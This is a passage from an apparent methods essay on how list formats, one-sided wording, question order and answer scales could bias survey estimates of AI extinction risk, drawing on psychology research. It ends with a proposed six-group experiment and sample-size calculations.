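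The equal-split model can fit the results if researchers differ in how they answer. Suppose that 24% of them have no real opinion and split evenly, giving extinction 20% on the list and 50% on the extinction-only question, while the rest ignore the format and give an average of 5.5% both times. The means are then exactly as before. The medians also stay equal, because 20% and 50% are both above the median of 5%.

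If this version is right, about a quarter of the answers to the extinction-only question should be exactly 50%, and they should come from people who wrote 20% on the list. Someone could check both predictions in the anonymised answers. However, at least 9% of researchers went from below 10% on the list to 10% or more on the extinction-only question. That counts against this version, because people who moved from 20% to 50% would have been above 10% both times.

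Individual answers could also help distinguish the two theories. If everyone had the same w, switching from the list to the extinction-only question would add about seven points to every answer. Under support theory, with the unnamed outcomes at half weight, the switch would add about one point for someone who wrote 1% on the list, between four and five points for 5%, and 15 points for 25%. Most of the rise would then come from researchers who were already worried.

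If the gap between the two kinds of question came from the pull of the equal split, which weakens with knowledge, it should have been smaller among researchers who had thought hard about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their gap instead seems to have been larger, with a median four points higher on the extinction-only questions than on the list. But these researchers may not have known more about the subject, and the published figures for their answers to the list conflict.

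### When naming an outcome makes it seem less likely

Including good outcomes on the list should lower the answer for extinction only if unpacking raises support, and often it does not. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the basic effect three times in a 1997 study and found it twice. In one case, people gave a higher probability to "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "death from homicide". In the other, they judged a "not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than a trial not ending in a guilty verdict, probably because a hung jury is easy to forget.

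Hadjichristidis and colleagues had found the opposite with other causes of death. Students gave "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "death from a natural cause". The natural causes that most readily come to mind are heart disease and cancer. Someone who reads the longer description may think of asthma and the flu instead, which seem less likely to kill.

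In a 2001 experiment, 162 first-year students in Britain and the US judged the likelihood of outcomes in several scenarios. One scenario described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". For a second group, the wording was "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and for a third, "horses or some other types of pets". It is easy to imagine a child hating tarantulas, and harder to imagine one hating horses. Across the scenarios, the average judged probability was 56% with no example, 57% with an example that was easy to imagine and 45% with one that was harder to imagine.

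Two further groups read the examples in a list of words to memorise and then answered the question with no example in it. Their averages were both 55%, so having an unlikely example in mind made no difference unless it was part of what people were judging. This suggests that mentioning human flourishing on an earlier page of an AI survey might affect answers less than including it in the question, although memorising a word is a much weaker reminder than estimating a probability.

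In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues confirmed that listing typical examples of an event, such as a businessman's dealings with a European country, had no effect on its judged probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it. They explain this by suggesting that people already interpret a broad category through its typical members, so naming those members adds nothing, while naming atypical ones can draw attention away from the typical ones. Atypical examples can also raise the judged probability when the evidence for them is strong.

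In AI surveys, the direction of the effect could therefore depend on which good outcome the survey lists. People probably already think of "AI helps to cure many diseases" when they imagine AI going well, so adding it may change nothing. Some respondents would also consider "People copy their minds into computers and live for a million years" a very good outcome, but most people may find it far-fetched. Listing it may then make good outcomes as a whole seem less likely and so raise the probability people give to extinction. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI outcomes, and the examples in these experiments were of the event people were judging, not its alternative.

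The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 people in total. For example, some participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" in the next month, while others read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Overall, participants gave higher probabilities when the examples were more varied, although the categories were identical. A survey that described good outcomes as new vaccines, new drugs and new cancer treatments might therefore make them seem less likely than one that mentioned better medicine, less poverty and cleaner energy.

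Separate judgments do not always add up to more than 100%. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions in which the total is less than 100%. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, this happened with pairs of possibilities that both had little support. Human extinction and a permanent utopia may both seem hard to believe in, so we can't infer from the physicians' total of 164% that separate judgments of these two outcomes would also add up to more than 100%.

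Support theory also has difficulty explaining why the question about human inability to control AI got a higher mean than the broader question about AI advances. Hadjichristidis and colleagues mention an experiment that might explain it. People read a description of Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, and found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". A realtor does not fit the description, so adding that option reduced support for the statement. In the same way, "AI advances" brings to mind translation software and medical scanners as well as machines that escape control, and most of these do not fit with the end of humanity. The equal-split model does not explain the difference between the two AI questions, because both have two categories.

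### A list with good outcomes has its own bias

If one-sided questions exaggerate the risk, it is tempting to conclude that a list with good outcomes gives the true figure. The formula does not support that. The difference between a person's answer and belief is

w/n + (1 − w)q − q = w(1/n − q),

which is zero only if w is zero or if the person happens to believe exactly 1/n. A list of five pulls every answer towards 20%. Someone who believes 5% writes 8%, and someone who believes 40% writes 36%. Worried and unworried people therefore look more alike than they are.

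More categories would lower the answer further. For the person who believes 5%, with w at 0.2, the formula gives these answers:

| Number of categories | Equal split | Answer for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 2% | 4.4% |

The list of twenty gives the right answer only because one twentieth is 5%. Someone who believed the probability was 1% would need a list of a hundred, and survey writers can't choose the number of categories to match beliefs they haven't yet measured. The formula is also least reliable for long lists, because few people would treat fifty outcomes as separate starting points.

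The balance between good and bad categories has its own effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will be bad overall, and w is again 0.2. The AI Impacts list has two bad categories out of five, so the equal split for "bad" is 40% and the person's total for the two is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%.

With three bad categories out of five, the total becomes

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%.

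Equal numbers of good and bad categories would avoid favouring one side, but they would still pull the total probabilities of the two sides closer together. A respondent with good reason to think one side far more likely would then appear less sure than they are.

Drawing on support theory, Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, rather than set one specific possibility against an unspecified remainder. By that standard, the extinction-only question is poor. A list can also fail, as Zhang and Dafoe's did by giving an example only for its worst outcome. A list would have the opposite fault if it named three ways for AI to enrich human life but covered all the bad outcomes with the single word "catastrophe".

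## Separate, one-sided and reordered questions outside AI

When a survey lists outcomes whose probabilities must total 100%, a respondent can raise the probability of extinction only by lowering another. Many surveys instead ask about one outcome at a time, without this check on answers that are too high. Researchers have studied such questions both in studies where people estimate probabilities, such as their own chance of reaching old age, and in studies, mostly opinion polls, where people say what they favour or oppose. The studies of probabilities are a better guide to surveys about AI risk, because two probabilities can contradict each other in a way that two opinions usually can't.

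### Living to 85 or dying by 85

The closest parallel to asking separately about good and bad futures comes from research on retirement planning. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked half of their participants for the chance that they would live to a given age or older, and the other half for the chance that they would die at that age or younger. Everyone answered for several ages.

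The first study had 1,444 American participants aged 18 to 83. On average, the "live to" group gave themselves a 55% chance of being alive at 85. The "die by" group gave themselves a 68% chance of being dead by that age, which leaves a 32% chance of being alive. The two averages add up to 123%.

The two probabilities should total slightly more than 100%, because someone who dies aged 85 has both lived to 85 and died at 85 or younger. But only about one person in 25 dies at that age, so most of the excess is a framing effect.

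To express the gap in years, Payne and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found the age at which the chance of having died reached 50%. Across three studies with 2,300 people, this age was 7.4 to 9.2 years higher in the "live to" group.

*Family, friends and framing* (Teppa, Thorp and Bateman, 2015) repeated the comparison in the Netherlands and Australia, with answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The table converts all answers into the chance of being alive at 85.

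| Study | Valid answers from | "Live to" | "Die by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and colleagues, first study | about 1,200 Americans | 55% | 32% |
| Payne and colleagues, second study | up to 514 Americans aged 45 to 65 | 52% | 30% |
| Teppa and colleagues, Netherlands | about 1,300 people | 52% | 38% |
| Teppa and colleagues, Australia | about 1,850 people | 60% | 35% |

Most people think extinction is much less likely than living to 85, so the answers for age 100 may be more informative. The Dutch gave themselves a 13% chance of reaching 100 when the question was about living and 9% when it was about dying. The Australians' answers were 26% and 13%. The gaps are smaller in percentage points than at 85, but the Australians' figure was still twice as high when the question was about living. If questions about AI work the same way, asking for the chance of extinction could produce a much higher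 figure than asking for the chance of avoiding it and subtracting the answer from 100%.

Neither wording is always more accurate. According to a summary of the American studies in the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022), people in both groups underestimated their chance of reaching ages below 80 and overestimated their chance of reaching ages above 80. The "live to" answers were closer to official figures below 80, and the "die by" answers were closer above 80. Asking about survival therefore increased the error at ages where people were already too optimistic about surviving.

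### Why the two answers total more than 100%

The two main explanations for the effects of lists don't predict this result. In support theory, the chance of living and the chance of dying are shares of the same total support, so they must add up to 100%. The equal-split model has the same implication. If q is a person's real belief about living to 85 and w is the pull of the equal split, the two answers total

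[w/2 + (1 − w)q] + [w/2 + (1 − w)(1 − q)] = 100%.

The medical students who judged a patient's chances of dying and surviving in hospital behaved this way, and their average estimates totalled 99%. People thinking about their own deaths did not, so something else must have affected their answers.

Payne and colleagues think the difference comes from the order in which thoughts come to mind. According to query theory, which the psychologist Eric Johnson and colleagues developed, people form a judgment by asking themselves a series of questions. Someone who reads "live to 85" first looks for reasons to expect a long life, perhaps a grandmother who reached 95. They then have more trouble recalling opposing reasons, such as a family history of heart disease. Someone who reads "die by 85" first looks for reasons to expect an earlier death, such as the heart disease.

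In the third study, participants listed their thoughts before giving a probability, and later marked each thought as about living, dying or neither. The "live to" group had more thoughts about living and fewer about dying, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Life Expectancy Predictions*, a summary by the study's funder. People with more positive thoughts about being alive at 85 also gave it a higher probability. This is decent evidence for the theory, but the thoughts explained only part of the gap, and healthy people would have both more positive thoughts and higher estimates under either wording.

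Under support theory, naming the good outcomes in a question about AI is enough to lower the extinction answer. Under query theory, it also matters which side people think about first, so mentioning flourishing might lower the answer less if the question mentions extinction first.

Some of the gap may arise later, when people turn a belief into a number. *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) gives the example of a woman who always reports five percentage points more than she believes. If she believes she has a 15% chance of being alive at some age, she writes 20%. If she is asked about being dead by that age, the same belief becomes 85% and she writes 90%. Her two answers total 110%, and the second implies a 10% chance of being alive instead of 20%.

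To explain the whole excess in the first American study, this habit would have to add 11.5 points to every answer. It can't add that much to every AI researcher's answer, since at least half of them gave extinction 5% or less. But Comerford and Robinson found signs of a milder distortion in their own survey of 417 people in the UK. Of the 21 people who were certain they would reach 65, 18 had written 100% for living and only three 0% for dying.

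When Comerford and Robinson asked for percentages, they found the usual gap, with a life expectancy six or seven years shorter in the "die by" group. Their main result was that the gap reversed when people named an age instead. The "die by" group then gave an age three years older than the "live to" group. In a second, representative British sample, the averages were 83.5 years for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to". Comerford and Robinson had not expected the reversal and could not explain it. Teppa and colleagues had found that the gap nearly disappeared, but did not reverse, when Dutch participants named the age they were equally likely to die before or after.

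Surveys about extinction nearly always ask for percentages, the format in which naming an outcome raised the probability respondents gave it. But the reversal suggests that one-sided wording may not push every kind of answer in the same direction. It could affect estimates of the year by which AI will have caused a catastrophe quite differently from estimates of the probability of one by 2100.

*Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* notes that older studies comparing survival and mortality wording, many of them about medical decisions, also had mixed results, with some finding no significant effect and others only a small one. The large gap for life expectancy may therefore depend on people having many personal memories to search for reasons they might live long or die early. AI researchers have no memories of extinction, although they have read many arguments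 about it.

### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people also answer 50% to separate percentage questions when they mean that they don't know, whichever side the question names. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) describes a wave of the American Health and Retirement Study in which 23% of people gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. In a follow-up question, 63% of that group said they did not think living to 75 and dying before then were equally likely.

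For a coin toss, this habit does no harm. For an unlikely disaster it can do a lot. Suppose nine in ten respondents give extinction 5% on average, and the tenth writes 50% to mean "no idea". The mean is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%,

almost twice what people with an opinion believe. Asking a separate question about flourishing would not fix this, because the same person can write 50% again.

People also differ in how willing they are to use the ends of the scale. When a European survey asked people over 50 for their chance of living another 11 to 15 years, 25% in Ireland answered 100%, but only 5% did in the Czech Republic. Comerford argues that differences in optimism don't adequately explain this. If they did, answering 100% and answering 0% should be strongly negatively correlated, but the correlations were weak, from −0.042 in Greece to −0.125 in Ireland. Two respondents who share the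 same belief that extinction is very unlikely might likewise give different answers, one 0% and the other 1% or 2%.

### Imagining a disaster, and considering the opposite

People may have to imagine extinction to answer a question about it, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In an experiment before the 1976 US election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group gave him.

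Derek Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people became more confident in a possibility after imagining it or explaining how it could come about. Koehler argues that people do both tasks by temporarily assuming that the possibility is true. They then look at how well it fits the evidence and pay too little attention to how well the alternatives fit. On this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it.

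These findings are about probabilities, but the tasks took more effort than a survey question. A respondent can write "5%" for extinction without imagining how it would happen. The effect should be larger in surveys that first describe how a disaster would unfold, or ask people to explain their reasoning before they answer. An instruction to assume that HLMI exists also fits Koehler's description, so it might raise people's confidence that HLMI will be built, but not necessarily that it will be dangerous.

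Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students in 1985 to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it after imagining it. Those who read about vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Human extinction is probably hard to imagine too, so some people who try will fail, and may take their failure as evidence that it won't happen.

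Considering the other side can reduce the bias that comes from thinking about only one. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence to read. People who were told to be fair and unbiased still became more convinced of their original view. Asking people to consider how they would have judged each study if its results had gone the other way largely removed the bias. That experiment concerned attitudes and the evaluation of evidence, but Edward Hirt and Keith Markman later found a similar benefit for probabilities. In their experiments, explaining any second outcome that people found plausible reduced the bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first.

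By this reasoning, an alternative outcome doesn't have to be good to correct an extinction estimate. "AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, like electricity" might correct it better than "AI brings permanent utopia", because more people can believe it. Asking people to imagine too many alternatives can also backfire. When Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently, the difficulty of finding ten made the actual outcome seem more inevitable. Listing two did not have this effect.

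### Whether severe outcomes seem more likely

People might also exaggerate the chance of extinction because it would be so terrible. This is hard to test with real events, since terrible events tend to be rare and get a lot of news coverage. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the probability in a picture.

Participants saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree in a farmer's orchard. They estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick an apple from a yellow tree if she chose at random. Half read that the yellow trees had sour apples, and the other half that the apples were fatally poisonous. Both groups saw the same grids, but the group that read about poisonous apples gave higher probabilities.

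The effect also appeared in two repeats of the experiment, but it was small. The type of apple accounted for about 9% of the variation between people's average answers in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third.

The effect also seems to depend on whether anyone can prevent the harm. Harris ran another experiment about a pilot who has to drop a bomb, which might land harmlessly in a river. People gave about the same probability that it would miss the river whether the land around it was a crowded city or empty fields. The analysis included only 61 people, so it could have missed a small effect, but the result fits the explanation that Harris and colleagues prefer. The farmer can keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an estimate that is too low could lead to her death, while one that is too high would only deprive her of a few apples. It makes sense to err on the high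 side when underestimating is so much worse than overestimating.

A hypothetical researcher thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. If underestimating by a point is as bad as overestimating by a point, her best answer is the middle one, 5%. If underestimating is three times as bad, her best answer is 10%, the lowest of the five values with at least a 75% chance of being high enough. She might reasonably answer this way if she expects governments to act on the survey.

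This caution would raise the answer to a one-sided question, but it could also raise the answer on a balanced list, since extinction is equally bad on both, so it can't easily explain a difference between formats. There is also little evidence of the reverse bias, in which people think good outcomes are more likely because they want them. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for this bias in about 1,300 probability judgments in 1995 and found that people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only 30% of them.

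### "Forbid", "allow" and "or oppose"

Opinion pollsters have long known that naming one side of an issue can change the answers. In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. 75% of people opposed the speeches when asked whether the United States should allow them, but only 54% did when asked whether it should forbid them.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a large gap again in the 1970s, but a much smaller one for X-rated films and cigarette advertising. Their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, reports dozens of split-ballot experiments. Bregje Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, combined later experiments, whose results varied a good deal between questions and studies. Overall, people are more likely to say "no" to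 forbidding something than "yes" to allowing it.

People seem to think of the same opinions whether a question says "forbid" or "allow". Holleman concludes in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* that people with similar attitudes translate those attitudes into answers differently depending on which verb is used. "Yes, forbid it" sounds harsh and "yes, allow it" sounds like approval, so someone who mildly dislikes the speeches may answer "no" to both questions.

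This applies directly to polls on whether governments should forbid or allow the development of very powerful AI. It is less relevant to questions that ask for the probability of extinction, because people with lukewarm views can give a percentage instead of choosing between two strong words. Polls that ask whether extinction is "likely" are in between, since each respondent has to decide how high a probability counts as likely.

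Schuman and Presser also tested two ways of making a one-sided question more balanced. Changing "Do you favor" to "Do you favor or oppose" made practically no difference, presumably because everyone already knew they could say no. Adding an argument for the opposing side typically moved answers by around ten percentage points. For example, one version of a question asked whether all workers at a unionised company should have to join the union, and another added the alternative of leaving it to the individual.

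A question about the probability of extinction already includes the equivalent of "or oppose", because anyone can answer 0%. Adding "or will this not happen?" should therefore change the answers very little. A phrase such as "or will AI bring great human flourishing?" is harder to classify, because it names a specific alternative, as the union question did, but gives no reason to expect it. Schuman and Presser's results suggest that it would have less effect than the counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll of the public, after which about half of the participants lowered their estimates. But Schuman and Presser asked only about attitudes, and people can drop a weakly held attitude after hearing a good argument without having made a mistake.

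### What an earlier question does to a later one

The order of separate questions can greatly affect the answers. In a famous 1948 example, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters. Stark and colleagues recount that 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters.

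Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and still found a gap of about 20 points. They attribute the gap to a norm of even-handedness. Most people want Russia to admit American reporters, and once they have said so, it seems unfair to refuse Russian reporters the same right. Stark and colleagues tested two classic order effects, including one based on this norm, with 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. Both effects appeared in the countries that met the conditions for them.

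The 36-point effect on the reporters' question is a poor guide to AI surveys. That question was about what the country should do, and fairness gave people a good reason to change their answer. Fairness is not a reason to give extinction a higher probability after giving flourishing a high one.

In *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002), David Moore distinguishes four patterns in pairs of Gallup poll questions. For each pair, some people got one question first and some got the other. The table shows how the percentages changed when a question moved from first to second place. The last two columns apply each pattern to an invented group that would give extinction 10% and flourishing 40% when asked about that outcome first.

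| Pattern | Moore's example | Extinction, asked after flourishing | Flourishing, asked after extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the answers move closer together | Bill Clinton is honest, 50% to 57%; Al Gore is honest, 68% to 60% | Above 10% | Below 40% |
| Contrast: the answers move further apart | Newt Gingrich is honest, 41% to 33%; Bob Dole is honest, 60% to 64% | Below 10% | Above 40% |
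| Additive: both answers rise | Many white people dislike black people, 41% to 53%; many black people dislike white people, 46% to 56% | Above 10% | Above 40% |
| Subtractive: both answers fall | Admit Pete Rose to baseball's Hall of Fame, 64% to 52%; admit Joe Jackson, 45% to 33% | Below 10% | Below 40% |

Each pattern has a plausible explanation. Respondents who have just written 40% for flourishing might start from that number and adjust it too little for extinction, which would produce consistency. Or extinction might seem far-fetched next to something they consider fairly likely, which would produce contrast. The additive pattern could arise if a question about flourishing made people think about immensely powerful machines, so that any extreme outcome became easier to believe. The subtractive pattern would appear if people felt they had already used 40 of their 100 points, even though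 nobody had told them to make the answers add up to 100.

The names describe patterns in the numbers and can be misleading about the reasons for them. An optimist who has just predicted flourishing may want to sound consistently optimistic, and so give extinction 5% instead of 10%. That answer would count as contrast in the table because it moves the numbers further apart, even though the motive was consistency. Moore's pairs did not have this problem, because a high answer to one question did not count against a high answer to the other.

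Two of the four patterns raise the extinction answer and two lower it. To tell which one applies, a survey would need to ask the questions in both orders and compare the answers to each. Moore's examples are mostly about attitudes and don't favour any one pattern for AI. The pair about racial dislike is the closest to a probability question, since it asks people to estimate a fact, and both answers rose. But a person can easily believe that dislike runs in both directions, while flourishing and extinction exclude each other.

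Order matters in a different way when one question covers part of another. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 61% of people said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The figure was 48% among people who had first been asked about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious birth defect. Not wanting more children may have seemed a less compelling reason by contrast with a birth defect. People may also have set aside cases involving birth defects, which they had already dealt with, and answered only about the rest. Stark and colleagues found this effect even in some countries where neither explanation should apply, so its cause remains unclear.

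*Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a similar telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. Answers about the state's economy changed when the question followed a similar one about the local economy. People who have just discussed their own town may take "the state" to mean the rest of the state.

This is a risk for surveys about AI, whether they ask for attitudes or probabilities. Suppose a respondent gives extinction a 6% chance and is then asked for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, which includes extinction. If she thinks that extinction is already covered, she may write 4%, for the other extremely bad outcomes only, when her answer should be 10%. AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" outcomes first, which avoids this misunderstanding.

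### What people infer from the answer scale

Respondents can also pick up hints from the answers on offer. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argues that people treat a survey as a kind of conversation. They assume that everything in it, including the range of the answer scale, is there for a reason, and they use it to work out what the researcher means and what other people usually say.

In a 1985 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". On the first scale, 16% of people reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% on the second. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was about average and placed themselves in relation to it.

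The numbers printed beside the answers can change what the answers mean to people. In another of these experiments, people rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a point in the lower half, compared with 13% when it ran from −5 to +5. People took 0 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean outright failure.

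The question about success calls for a self-assessment, and the one about television calls for a fact that people remember poorly. Neither calls for a probability, but the television result probably carries over well to estimates of the chance of extinction, because scales influence people most when they have little else to base an answer on, and almost everyone has little to base such an estimate on. If the lowest option is "under 5%", as it was for the Harvard audience, a person who believes 0.1% has to choose the most extreme answer and may conclude that most people think the risk is higher. Adding options for "under 0.01%" and "0.01% to 0.1%" would make the same belief look ordinary, and would probably lower the answers of people who had no firm belief.

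## Designing a fair question and a decisive test

Research on lists, question order and answer scales suggests several reasons why a one-sided question might raise the probability people give to extinction. Only an experiment about AI can show whether it does, and by how much. A good design would randomly assign respondents to six groups and tell them all to assume that HLMI will exist at some point.

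| Group | What its members estimate |
|---|---|
| Bad only | The chance of an extinction-level outcome |
| Good only | The chance of a comparably extreme good outcome |
| Bad first | The extinction-level outcome, then the good one on a new page |
| Good first | The good outcome, then the extinction-level one on a new page |
| Three-outcome list | Both extremes and "anything else", totalling 100% |
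| Five-outcome list | Both extremes, "otherwise good", "neutral" and "otherwise bad", totalling 100% |

Every group would see the same descriptions of the two extremes and type percentages into the same kind of box. This would avoid a problem with the AI Impacts questions, where "extremely bad" covers more than extinction.

The experiment should also come before any other questions about risk. *Question Wording*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes a Texas poll for the tobacco industry, which opposed the state's attorney general. At first, 42% of respondents wanted to re-elect him, but 21% did after hearing a series of slanted statements about his positions. Questions about the harms of AI are much milder than those statements, but they could still affect later answers.

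### What each comparison isolates

The main test compares the bad-only group with the good-first group. Both groups give a probability for extinction that doesn't have to add up to 100% with other answers, but the good-first group has just considered an enormous benefit. If the bad-only group gives extinction a higher probability, the likely reason is that it wasn't asked about the good outcome.

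The good-first group's practice at thinking about HLMI could also explain its lower extinction answers. A seventh group could test this by first estimating the chance that AI changes very little. If its extinction answers matched those of the good-first group, an earlier question about any alternative, even one that isn't good, would be enough to lower them.

The bad-first group provides a check on the bad-only group. Its members don't see the question about the good outcome until they have submitted their answer about extinction. Up to that point both groups take the same survey, provided that the introduction doesn't mention a second question, the progress bar looks the same and nobody can go back to change an answer. Their extinction answers should therefore differ only by chance. A difference larger than chance would likely produce would suggest a fault, such as a software error or more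 people quitting in one group, and would cast doubt on the other comparisons too. If the answers match, researchers can combine the two groups into one twice the size, as long as they planned this in advance.

The good-only group lets researchers test whether one-sided questions inflate probability estimates only for bad outcomes. They can compare its estimates for flourishing with those of the bad-first group, which is asked about extinction first. If the good-only group's estimates are higher, one-sided questions probably inflate estimates for whichever outcome they ask about.

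The three-outcome list has the same two extremes as the paired questions, but it shows them together, adds an "anything else" box and requires the answers to total 100%. Comparing it with the good-first group measures the combined effect of those changes. The five-outcome list keeps the same extremes but divides "anything else" into three parts, so comparing the two lists shows the effect of adding categories.

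These groups would also put the equal-split model to a proper test. Fitted to the 2023 means for two and five categories, the model predicts a mean for three:

0.24 × 33% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 12%.

A third result, unlike the first two, could prove the model wrong. The model also predicts no difference between the bad-only and good-first groups, at least if people treat each question separately, because the extinction question has two categories in both groups.

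### How many people it would take

An experiment should be large enough to detect a gap like the one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 38% of answers on the list and 47% on the plain extinction-only question were 10% or more. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). To tell apart two shares, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

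n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 38% and 47%,

n = 7.84 × (0.236 + 0.249) / 0.0081 ≈ 470.

A smaller gap takes many more people, because the difference is squared.

| Shares to tell apart | People per group | Six groups | Invitations at a 15% response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% and 47% | 470 | 2,820 | 18,800 |
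| 38% and 43% | 1,500 | 9,000 | 60,000 |

Another survey the size of the 2023 one, which had 2,778 respondents, could just about detect the nine-point gap. Adding the experiment to an existing survey would cost little because, according to AI Impacts, respondents already receive about $50 each and the software already sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of them. A separate survey would cost about $141,000 in payments to respondents to detect the nine-point gap, and about $450,000 to detect the five-point gap.

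A nine-point difference is probably too much to expect in the main test, because that gap appeared when several features of the question changed together, and the main test changes much less. Combining the bad-only and bad-first groups would lower the smallest detectable difference slightly, to about eight points. To detect a five-point difference, AI Impacts would do better to drop most of the groups and divide a whole year's respondents between bad-only and good-first.

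Many surveys of researchers are too small to detect the nine-point gap reliably. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports answers from about 250 to 270 AI researchers for each of two ways of asking a question. A survey with groups of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about twelve points or more. The replication by Ding and Feldman set a higher standard, with a statistical power of more than 95% according to Peer Community In, which organises public peer review. Detecting the nine-point gap with that power would take about 780 people per group.

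A convincing negative result also requires large groups. With 470 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about six points either way, so a finding of no difference would still be compatible with a six-point effect. With 1,500 per group, the margin is about three and a half points.

Language models would be far cheaper to survey than people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the plain extinction-only question to 241 models in a single day. Anyone could put all six versions to models, but the results would be a poor guide to how people answer. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts,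 forecasters or the like. Kauk used only one wording and lists this as a limitation.

### Which summaries to report

When many people choose the same round number, the median can stay at that number even if a large share of answers move from above it to below it. Suppose 30% of a group answer below 5%, 25% answer exactly 5% and 45% answer above 5%, so the median is 5%. If a different question moved 19% of the group from above 5% to below it, 49% would answer below 5%, 25% exactly 5% and 26% above 5%, and the median would still be 5%.

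In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers made one percentage forecast about AI researchers and another about the public. The median was 50% for both, but the mean was 44% for the first and 53% for the second. The middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 60% for the first forecast and from 30% to 75% for the second.

The share of people at or above some threshold is more sensitive, but round numbers cause problems here too. Many people answer exactly 10%, and they count toward "at least 10%" but not "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same figures in different parts of their paper.

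The mean reflects changes anywhere on the scale, although a few very high answers can distort it. With 470 people per group, a survey could detect a difference of about four points in the mean if answers vary as much as they did in 2023. Researchers should choose one measure for the main test before they see the data, and then report the mean, the median, the quartiles and the shares at several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The shares who answered exactly 0% and exactly 50% are also useful, since some people write 50% when they have no idea. For the paired questions, researchers should report how many people gave two answers that total more than 100%.

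### Finding a good outcome as extreme as extinction

To match extinction more closely, a question could replace "rapid growth in human flourishing" with "human flourishing far beyond anything in history, lasting as long as humanity could survive, with people in control of their own future". The condition that people stay in control keeps the two outcomes separate, since permanent rule by kind machines could otherwise count as both.

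Whether this is really as good as extinction is bad depends on a person's values. Survey writers could test it with an imaginary gamble, in which people choose between the world as it is and a gamble with a probability p of the good outcome and 1 − p of extinction. If someone finds the two equally attractive, then

p × gain = (1 − p) × loss.

The two outcomes match in value if a respondent becomes willing to gamble between them when the chance of the good outcome reaches 50%. Someone who would accept only at 99% considers extinction 99 times as bad as the good outcome is good. Many people would probably refuse at any odds short of certainty. For them, no good outcome matches extinction in value, so survey writers can match only the scale and duration.

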